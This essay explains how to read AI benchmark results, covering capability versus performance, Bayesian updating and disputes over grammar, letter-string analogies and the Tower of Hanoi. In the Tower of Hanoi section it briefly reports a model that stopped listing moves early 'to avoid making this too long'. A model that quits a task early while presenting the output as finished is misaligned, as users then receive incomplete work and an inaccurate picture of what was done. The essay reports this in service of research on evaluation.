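# How to read AI benchmark results when the same output looks like both success and failure

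## Why one answer can count both for and against an AI system

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a way of marking the answers, that researchers use to judge what an AI system can do. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and critics publish the questions it got wrong. The two sides often cite the same output.

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a language model for the number of days from 3 March to 17 November. The model writes out the length of each month correctly and adds them up, but makes an off-by-one error in the last line and answers 258 instead of 259. An optimist posts the working as proof that the model can do calendar arithmetic, while a sceptic posts the last line as proof that it can't.

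Both of them have read the output correctly. They disagree about which claim it bears on, and about choices the evaluator made before the model answered: whether working earns credit, whether an interval of eight months is a fair example of the task, whether the model may use a calculator, whom to compare it with, and how many tries it gets. The slip would probably disappear with a calculator, and 258 looks rather good compared with the answers of people doing the sum in their heads.

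### The parts of a test

The date question is one item in a benchmark. The grader is whatever marks the output right or wrong, whether that is an answer key, a test suite that runs a program, a human judge or another model. If the key holds only the number 259, the model gets no credit for its working, but a judge who gives credit for method would award most of the marks.

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a system that acts in the world as a language model plus a harness, the software that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a function that takes a list of tokens (words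 or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Producing a readable answer also requires a tokenizer, which cuts the question into tokens, and a procedure for picking the next token from the scores. Harding and Sharadin count both of these, and the prompt, as conditions of the test rather than parts of the model, though they admit that where to draw this line is largely a matter of convention.

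Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting the model's best performance. For the date question, that might mean asking the model to show its working, giving it a solved example first, or allowing ten attempts. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. If that data included a web page with this question and the number 259, the model may reproduce the number without adding anything up.

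### "At least once", "usually" and "always"

"The model can do date sums" might mean that it gets one right at least once, that it usually gets them right, or that it always does. One success disproves "it cannot" and one failure disproves "it always does", but neither shows how often the model succeeds. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be 100% or as low as 5%, since a model with a 5% rate gets its first try right one time in twenty. It is especially hard to show that a model always succeeds. A model that fails once in a hundred attempts still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent attempts right in a row, so 300 straight successes only just make a 1% failure rate implausible.

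Each claim needs its own measurement. Researchers report the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k), the share it solves in all k attempts (pass^k), or its accuracy on single attempts. Anyone making a claim wider than the item itself must also decide which tasks the item represents, which is known as the reference class problem. A date sum, for example, could represent date sums of the same length, all date sums, or arithmetic in general.

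Which claim about a model matters depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin point out that if a capability is harmful, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. Someone who wants to use the same model for payroll needs to know whether it is reliably right. In the invented case, the answer 258 refutes only the claim that the model always gets date sums right. Neither that answer nor the optimist's one page of mostly correct working shows how often the model gets them right.

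### Capability and performance

The disagreement over "can" reflects a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Performance does not directly mirror competence, because ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan. The linguist has to work out from it which system of rules the speaker has mastered. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent of competence is capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion.

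Psychologists who study infants and animals adopted the distinction between performance and competence, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines had mostly neglected it. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked measurably longer at the floating object, which showed that the earlier failure came from the test. Adapting a test to its subject's limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot form English speech sounds, so one research team raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned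 some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capability for language.

Firestone drew three pieces of advice from similar work on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures.

- Put human limits on the machine. Classifiers were notorious for changing their answer when someone altered a picture too slightly for people to notice. Elsayed and colleagues required the alterations to work through a simulated human retina. The ones that survived fooled people too, at least at a glance: a cat altered to pass for a dog had acquired doglike features. Part of the difference lay in the eye.
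- Put machine limits on the human. Classifiers confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one remembers that they had to choose from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, and people picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict.
- Where equal conditions make no sense, fit the task to each. Ullman and colleagues had found that human recognition collapses suddenly once a fragment of a picture gets too small, while a classifier's accuracy fades gradually. They had selected the fragments for people. When Funke and colleagues selected fragments for the classifier, its accuracy fell off a cliff as well.

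These programs are old, but it is still useful to check whether something peripheral to the task could have caused a failure before concluding that the system lacks a capability.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin try to make the loose phrase "under suitable conditions" more precise. The natural first definition is that a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a way of picking tokens, under which it reliably succeeds across many items. They suspect that most machine-learning researchers work with roughly this idea. It handles unlucky failures well but coincidental successes badly. In one of their examples, the user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would conclude that it can add. They also imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks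 every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given answer, so it could match the best model in existence by luck. That success would refute the claim that UNIFORM cannot produce that string of text, which is a much weaker claim than the one evaluators usually argue about.

The account therefore adds a condition. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct across items whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was directed at the task. The shorthand for being directed at the task is that the model "tries", in quotation marks because the account doesn't require a will. The evaluator checks for this by changing the input. Changing 23 to 24 in "23 + 34" changes the sum, so the answer should change. Rewording the problem as "the sum of 23 and 34" doesn't change the sum, so the answer should stay the same. The "output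 57" prompt fails this check because it still produces 57 when 23 becomes 24. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and scores the rest, with less confidence the more outputs were discarded.

In a harder case, also invented, a model gets date sums wrong under every ordinary prompt but gets them right when the prompt opens with the words "You are the clerk of a Victorian almanac." The phrase contains no dates or answers. With it, the model's answers change when the dates change and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the question. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this model can do date sums, since success under one set of conditions is enough. That seems right, but it doesn't help a user who will never type the phrase. For this user, the account distinguishes a general capability from a deployment-specific one, which is judged only under the conditions the model will meet in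 use.

The almanac model does expose a gap in the check for "trying". If the evaluator treats the opening phrase as part of the input and rewords it too, the answers go wrong and the check rejects every success. The definition suggests holding the phrase fixed, but the check alone does not settle which words are conditions and which are input. Another problem is that someone who tries ten thousand strange openings will eventually find one that happens to work on the test items. Evaluators can address this by fixing the phrase first and then drawing new items, on which a merely lucky phrase should stop working. A prompt that spells out a complete method for date sums is even harder to judge, since the model may then only be good at following a recipe, and whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavioural tests have limits here,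 and that some questions about what a model is doing may require looking at its internal computations.

### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a failure it reads:

P(capable | failure) = P(failure | capable) × P(capable) ÷ [P(failure | capable) × P(capable) + P(failure | incapable) × P(incapable)]

As an illustration, suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. A capable model would fail this kind of item 30% of the time, because of slips and bad prompts, and an incapable one would fail it 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model is capable is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.475), or 24%. After a success, it is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.025), or 93%.

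A success moves the estimate further than a failure does because a capable model is fourteen times as likely as an incapable one to succeed (70% against 5%), while an incapable model is only about three times as likely as a capable one to fail. This difference depends on the numbers chosen. If contamination let an incapable model succeed half the time, a success would raise the estimate only to 58%. If elicitation were so poor that even a capable model succeeded only 20% of the time, a failure would barely lower the estimate.

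| Illustrative case | Capable model succeeds | Incapable model succeeds | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean items, decent elicitation | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |
| Contaminated items | 70% | 50% | 58% | 37.5% |
| Poor elicitation | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. With the figures in the top row, someone who started at 90% is still at 74% after a failure, and someone who started at 10% drops to 3%. Both have followed the rule correctly. More independent evidence would bring their estimates closer together. A second failure on an independent item takes someone who started at 50% down to 9%, but ten runs of one item under the same bad prompt provide little more evidence than one run.

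### Why some researchers give failures more weight

The sceptic's best argument is that incapable models succeed more often than one would think. Harding and Sharadin recount a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Three crude rules explained much of the score, among them accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on items built so that the rules gave the wrong answer. Contamination can also help incapable models succeed. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so high marks on that set were poor evidence of causal reasoning.

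Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this argument the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). A model with a capability should succeed at every task for which that capability is enough. If it fails at one, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. They cite as an example Tomer Ullman's 2023 work on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, in which small changes to a task disrupted the models' answers.

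The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a more general reason for distrusting machine successes, according to the blog post *Performance and Competence*. We may assume that a person who manages one sophisticated task can manage many others, but Brooks holds that this inference does not carry over to machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that benchmark performance may overestimate what a model can do in the real world. She quotes other scholars who warn that sweeping conclusions from narrow tests misdirect policy and investment.

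Occasional errors also matter in deployment because they compound over many steps. A system that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time completes the whole chain only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. The other 64% of attempts fail, which is a problem for anyone relying on the system even if it is capable of every step.

### Why others give successes more weight

The opposing argument is that capable models often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) object to a double standard. They say psychologists who study people infer competence from good performance and a lack of competence from bad performance, while researchers who study language models draw only the negative inference. Samuel Bowman similarly warns against "underclaiming", or understating what models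 can do, and Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same throughout, yet an evaluator who had stopped early would have recorded a failure and perhaps a missing capability.

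Sometimes a model fails because of the form in which it receives the input. Language models were widely mocked for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, the tokenizer may split the word into three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception. They also note that people fail in predictable ways without anyone drawing drastic conclusions. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark, and nobody infers that they cannot check a fact.

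This argument is weakened by the fact that a defender can always suggest one more obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking for the obstacle inside the model. Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) had already learned a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. Such evidence is hard to get for large models. It is easier to remove the plausible obstacles one at a time and see whether the model still fails. If good elicitation reduces a capable model's failure rate to 5%, a failure lowers the illustrative estimate from 50% to 5%.

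Firestone describes a failure that did hold up under scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. The pictures were plain, there were only two possible answers, and blurred vision could not explain the result. People needed six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone allows that a cleverer test might still reveal the capability, but he takes the result as good evidence that those networks lacked it.

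## Grammar and analogy tests: were people and models tested alike?

Two disputes from the early 2020s were about whether researchers had given people and language models the same test. One involved nested grammar and the other analogies between strings of letters. The models, from GPT-2 to early versions of GPT-4, are now obsolete, but the test items are short enough to work through by hand, so a reader can see exactly where the two sides disagree.

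### Three extra words

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models match verbs to their subjects when one clause sits inside another. One test sentence begins "The keys that the man holds are". "Keys" goes with "are", and in the inner clause "man" goes with "holds". A longer version adds "near the cabinet" to the inner clause, giving "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

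The researchers varied which nouns were singular and which were plural, then checked whether a model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts each word from the words before it. On the short sentences, the models chose the right inner verb almost every time. On the long sentences, they scored below 50% when the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", where "holds" is right and "hold" is wrong. They still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its subject, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure.

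People had done better on such sentences, but their scores came from an earlier experiment by Lakretz and other colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). In it, 61 Italian psychology students read 540 sentences over two sessions and judged whether each sentence was correct. The words appeared one at a time, each for a quarter of a second.

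| | Students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Italian | English |
| Instructions | Look out for errors of grammar or meaning | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences before each session | None |
| Feedback | After every sentence | None |
| Task | Notice a wrong verb | Give the right verb the higher probability |
| Inner verb in the hardest sentences | Slightly better than chance | Worse than chance |

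The students' lead over chance in the last row was only marginally significant (p = 0.028, meaning that guessing would produce a result at least this good about 3% of the time). Lakretz and colleagues also tested two models trained on Italian, but they did badly even on the short sentences, probably because they had too little training.

### What the models did with examples

Andrew Lampinen argued in 2023 that the comparison confounded ability with preparation, because the students had practised and knew what to look for, while the models got a bare sentence. He put a few example sentences in the models' prompts to stand in for the students' practice. In the earlier comparison, GPT-2 had scored below chance on the hardest inner verbs. Millière and Rathkopf recount that, with examples, the models Lampinen tested did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any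 the students had seen. Lampinen also re-examined the human data and, according to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), found that the students started near chance on the difficult structures, even after their training.

The students had 80 practice items and 540 rounds of feedback, much more than the handful of example sentences the models saw, so if the examples count as teaching, the students had been taught too. A model would also need some orientation because, without instructions, it predicts how a text continues, and people who write sentences like these make agreement errors, especially when a plural noun comes between subject and verb. Writers' errors can't fully explain the models' errors, though, because GPT-2 preferred the wrong verb most of the time and writers presumably don't.

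The best evidence for a real limitation came from examining the networks' internal units. For the 2020 experiment, Lakretz and colleagues studied 20 recurrent networks, an older design than GPT-2's, each with 1,300 units. A few units carried the subject's number (singular or plural) across the sentence. When the researchers switched off the two most important ones, average accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell to chance. They reasoned that while these units were storing the fact that "keys" was plural, the network would have no robust way to store the fact that "man" was singular. They predicted that it would fail on the inner verb, and it did.

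A failure that researchers predict from a mechanism is better evidence about capability than a low score is. But this evidence covers recurrent networks, and the 2022 study acknowledged that nobody understood the corresponding mechanism in Transformers, the design used in GPT-2 and most later language models. If Transformers had the same bottleneck, a few examples in the prompt would probably not have raised them to human level, since such examples don't change the network's weights. Lampinen's result therefore refutes the general claim that language models can't handle these sentences. Researchers would have to retest GPT-2 with the same examples to learn whether it could have handled them.

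### An alphabet in the wrong order

The dispute over letter-string problems began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy problem. One kind was the letter-string problem, in which the solver sees abcd change to abce and has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem.

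Such strings are common on the internet, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. One way to check is to change the material but keep the reasoning the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues called problems changed this way counterfactual tasks. They expected a model with a general method to do about as well on these as on the originals. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but did worse than on the originals, which suggested that their skill was partly general and partly dependent on the usual conditions.

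Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and three GPT models on letter-string analogies, using alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whichever alphabet they got, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. The gap was much smaller on complicated problems because people found those hard too. With three complications added, such as a reversed target or irrelevant letters between the relevant ones, people solved 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%.

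### One item, two diagnoses

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an early version of this work and to a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. One item in the reply uses the alphabet xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. The solver learns that qahv changes to qahm and must change kwbf in the same way.

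1. Only the last letter changes, from v to m.
2. In this alphabet v is followed by g and then m, so the letter has moved two places forward.
3. The last letter of kwbf is f. After f come z and t, so the answer is kwbt.

Suppose a model answers kwbz instead, moving f one place rather than two. Webb and colleagues would say the model correctly identified the analogy, that the last letter moves forward, but miscounted the distance. Language models were known to count badly, and finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list requires counting.

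Lewis and Mitchell would attribute the error to the model's reasoning. The model can solve the same problem in the ordinary alphabet, where abcd becomes abcf and ijkl becomes ijkn. If it had a general grasp of "move it by the same amount", it should also solve the problem when the letters are reordered. Its failure to do so suggests that its earlier success relied on sequences it had seen many times.

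### The retest with code

Webb and colleagues tested their diagnosis by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Nobody told it to use code for counting, but it usually did, looking up each letter's position and working out the rule itself. The error counts in the reply imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems when the rule involved single steps and 30 of 60 when it involved double steps. These scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human scores, though with 60 problems each figure has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The results were nearly the same with a new shuffled alphabet, so the model hadn't simply memorised published answers.

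One group of errors fits the counting explanation especially well. In ten problems, the model had to extend a sequence with the letter two places further along. It got nine wrong, each time assuming a gap of one instead of using code to measure it. It did use code in the problem it got right.

The comparison is flawed, however, because GPT-4 could write out its reasoning at length only in the run with code, where it usually did so. The prompt for the run without code limited GPT-4 to giving the answer without explanation. The improvement could therefore have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. A third run, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the two effects.

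Lewis and Mitchell's fuller paper also has some evidence against the counting explanation. They asked the models which letter came immediately before or after a given letter in each strange alphabet, and the models were generally accurate. The simplest problems needed only single steps of this kind, yet the models often failed them. A defender of the counting explanation can reply that a step is easier to do alone than in the middle of a problem, which is true of people too.

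Counting is an even less convincing explanation for Lewis and Mitchell's results on number grids. In these problems the solver uses the pattern in a three-by-three grid to fill in a missing cell. On the original grids, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4 dropped to 48% while people scored 77%. In a separate check, GPT-4 had correctly said where the blank was in all nine cases. Filling a gap in the middle may itself be awkward for a model that produces text from left to right, but that is a different explanation and would need its own test. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, which counts against the idea that it had only learned familiar number patterns.

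The disagreement is also partly about marking. In one problem, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the solver has to make the same change to hrqaj. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the strange alphabet, which gives jrqah. A solver who swaps the second and fourth letters gets haqrj, which fits the example just as well but earns no credit. By Webb and colleagues' count, 46% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule like this one, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's early data.

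My own reading would be out of place in a scoresheet, but the evidence does support a split verdict.

The original study focused on performance without solved examples or other help, and under that condition, shuffling the alphabet hurt GPT-4's performance much more than people's. The retest refutes the broader claim that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy about unfamiliar material, regardless of which of the two aids improved its performance.

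### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf use both disputes to illustrate what they call anthropocentric bias, which is judging models by human standards without justifying the choice. They distinguish two forms of it.

One is auxiliary oversight, their name for reading every failure as a missing capability. A side demand (their term is "auxiliary task demand") must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capability that the test is meant to measure. They take an example from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who compared two ways of testing grammar. One asked a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task on top of following grammar. Lakretz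 and colleagues had used probabilities, so their test did not place this demand on the models.

The two conditions fit the grammar dispute well. Knowing that an experimenter is interested in verbs is clearly separate from being able to match a verb to its subject. Counting is a harder case. Analogy in general doesn't require it, but in the kwbf problem the relation to carry over is a number of places in a list, so a solver who can't count them hasn't fully identified the relation. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of the steps, and suggest that this is easier for people than for models because people can look back at the alphabet.

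The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't solve these puzzles by writing code to find a letter. Millière and Rathkopf think this doesn't matter if the method is general. A model that uses an unfamiliar algorithm for addition can still add, unlike one that looks up memorised sums and so can't handle a new one. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, the only undisputed examples of thinking with language, but they don't think a machine must match them in every detail.

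### Passing a human test by another route

A test can also overestimate a model's ability. Melanie Mitchell makes this argument in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. A test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people solve it, but a model may instead pick up on accidental clues, as BERT did. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading people's expressions, because the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

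Lewis and Mitchell found possible clues of this kind in the story problems from the original analogy study. The solver reads a story and picks which of two others has the same pattern of cause and effect. In many of the problems, the correct story also matched the first story sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it on style alone. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall more than people's did. In the original data, GPT-4 also did better when the correct story came first (16 of 18 problems right) than when it came second (11 of 18).

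The worry remains with newer models. Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers and had to produce the grid and state the rule. When their grid was correct, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle, o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini based a rule on the numerical values of the colour codes, which were irrelevant to the puzzle and which people never saw.

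In the same experiment, the models did badly when they received the puzzles as images, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy alone would have overstated their reasoning on the text version and understated it on the images. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, including the incorrect grids.

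Reasoning models such as o3 write out long working before they answer, whereas Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only an answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that more working raises scores in mathematics and science. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work, so the scores they report shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

### What a fair comparison has to equalise

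Instructions are the easiest part of a test to match between people and models. Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompt formats for the letter strings, including one close to the instructions people received, and reported the one that worked best for the models. People were not tested with several wordings in this way, so if anything the comparison favoured the models.

Lewis and Mitchell's participants tried one simple problem and then saw its solution, while the models' prompt contained no separate solved problem. Lampinen's objection therefore applies to their study too, but more weakly, because one example is much less practice than the Italian students had.

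It is also unclear how much earlier experience should count as practice. Lakretz and colleagues defended their 2020 comparison as fair by pointing to experience before the test. Their network's training text had about 80 million words, more than a child hears in the first three years of life, and long nested sentences are rare both in that text and in what children hear. But the students they tested were 23 on average and had heard and read far more than a three-year-old. A comparison can also match people and models on lifetime experience but not on preparation on the day, or the reverse.

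Bored participants make careless mistakes. Lewis and Mitchell paid theirs and withheld the money from anyone who failed attention checks. A model can't get bored, but its results depend on how the evaluator asks. The best prompt for the number grids described the model as "a genius at solving analogy problems". In the run with code, GPT-4 sometimes replied that the pattern was too uncertain instead of answering, and Webb and colleagues reran it until it gave an answer.

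Researchers disagree most about side demands, because identical conditions can burden people and models differently. The Italian students saw one word at a time and couldn't look back, while a Transformer can draw on every earlier word in the sentence. Giving a model a code interpreter may remove an irrelevant obstacle, or it may do part of the task for the model. Millière and Rathkopf want people and models to face similar demands, as psychologists do when they compare species. To arrange that, an evaluator has to decide which demands are incidental, which is what researchers disagreed about in the letter-string dispute.

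An evaluator can partly address this by testing people with and without practice, and models with and without examples, written working and code. The results would show how much each kind of help contributes, but not whether a model that needs code to find the letter after next has the same ability as a person who can see it on the page.

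## Tower of Hanoi: what makes a task hard?

Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code because they thought counting was interfering with its reasoning. In June 2025 a much more public argument began over a similar question about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Reasoning models could write a correct program for the puzzle, but they made mistakes when they had to list the moves themselves. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a failure of reasoning, and about what makes one puzzle harder than another.

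### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the spare peg. A player with n disks therefore moves n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

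M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2^n − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

These solutions are long, but a player who knows the method never has to make a hard decision. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg in the same direction, going from the last peg back to the first. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, which is to move the smaller of the top disks on the other two pegs onto the larger.

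### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination and wanted puzzles they could make gradually larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
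| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed each list of moves. One illegal move failed the whole answer, but a solution with unnecessary moves still passed.

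On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to around zero once the puzzle was large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with eight. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning versions on small puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also failed on large ones.

Two other results seemed to show a problem more basic than carelessness. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well below the length limit. When the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

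### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One objection was that the longer solutions did not fit within the models' output limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Lawsen conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, well before reaching the limit, but suggested that they had chosen to stop early. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

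A second objection, which is beyond dispute, is that the original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. No answer to these puzzles could be scored as correct, not even the true answer that they were impossible. They are an extreme case of the broken test items also found in coding benchmarks.

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens and, he reported, were highly accurate. He acknowledged in a footnote that he could not afford enough trials for firm statistics, and the comment gives no success rates.

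The program test shows that a model can fail to list the moves and still produce the method. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out the method itself, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the model may have reproduced a program from its training data. An evaluator could check this by changing the input, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, for example by asking for a program that starts from a scrambled position.

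### Apple's replies

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept their conclusion but removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which they described as less suitable for testing planning, and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Their best argument against the output limit as the explanation was the position of the first wrong move. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that runs out of room, or stops early to save space, should produce a correct but incomplete list, whereas these lists went wrong near the beginning.

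River Crossing supplied a second argument. With three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, which fits easily within any output limit, yet the models mostly failed, sometimes as early as the fourth crossing.

Some critics had blamed the randomness in how models pick tokens, since a longer answer involves more random picks that could go wrong. The researchers therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token. It did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, and its success rate at eight disks fell from 18% under the ordinary setting to zero.

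The reply about supplied methods is less convincing. Critics had suggested that supplying a method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because the models already knew it, so the researchers also supplied one for Checker Jumping and saw no improvement. But the Checker Jumping method was a search procedure, in which the model tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still had to search, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't carry out a list of prescribed steps.

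Shojaee and colleagues compared a model that answers with a program to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. But Lawsen asked the models to write the program themselves, and a student who writes correct integration software has also shown some understanding.

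### How small errors compound

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets T moves right in a row with probability p^T. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it solves the puzzle with eight disks (255 moves) 77% of the time and with ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
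|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

The middle row falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure, even though the model is equally good at every move. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, and someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the model can no longer reason at around 11 disks.

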